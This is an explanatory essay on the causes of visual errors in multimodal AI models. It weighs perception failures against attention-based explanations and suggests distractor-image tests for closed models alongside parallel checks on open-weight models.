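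The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its creators kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) found that six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, performed well on recognition, counting and reading text in images. Perception still causes many errors on harder material. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models and attributed 53% to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In tasks about how mechanisms work, the most common cause of failure was a missed visual cue. Missed cues are consistent with the attention explanation, but a model can also miss a cue because its encoder failed to represent it.

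### What researchers can test in the strongest models

Researchers can inspect attention weights only in models whose weights they can access, and most of the attention studies use open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their results often don't carry over even to similar models. Moving attention away from the system prompt changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers substantially but had little consistent effect on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Gemma 4's attention sinks affect its output, while those in several other models barely do. VRGA helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B most on HaloQuest and slightly harmed the much larger Qwen3-VL-30B. A closed model several generations ahead may not behave like any of them.

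To study closed models, researchers have to change the input and observe the answer. Jawaid and colleagues added random pixel noise to computer-generated scenes and asked ten hosted models the same questions again. At the heaviest noise setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 points, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1, and Claude Opus 5 lost the most, at 6.1.

The researchers call this limited degradation, but the raw scores understate the losses. Their main results imply that always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score about 37%. If the same baseline applies to the noise test, Claude Opus 5 lost about a quarter of its advantage over it. Even so, the models already made most of their errors on the clean images, so grain can't have caused those errors.

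This result is weak evidence about the effects of clutter or distractors, because grain contains no object that a model could wrongly base its answer on. *RECAP* (2026) describes a more relevant edit, which pastes a small unrelated icon into a corner of the image without covering anything the question depends on. The edit changes only the image's pixels, so researchers could use it on a closed model. Sun and colleagues included GPT-5 in their distractor test, and it lost some accuracy, but much stronger models have appeared since.

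An input test can show that distractors cause errors, but not that they do so through attention. The provider's system may also shrink the image or let the model zoom, which would change the effect of an edit without the researcher knowing. Useful controls would keep the image's dimensions fixed and vary the distractor's content. For a question about a blue kite, a researcher could add a red kite, a red umbrella or a plain grey patch of the same size. If "red" became a common answer only with the red kite, the model would probably be confusing similar objects rather than reacting to clutter in general.

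Researchers could also run the same images through the largest open-weight models, where they can record and alter attention, and check whether the closed models make the same errors. Matching errors would not prove a shared mechanism, but they would make the results from these open models more relevant to the closed ones than results from LLaVA-1.5-7B are.
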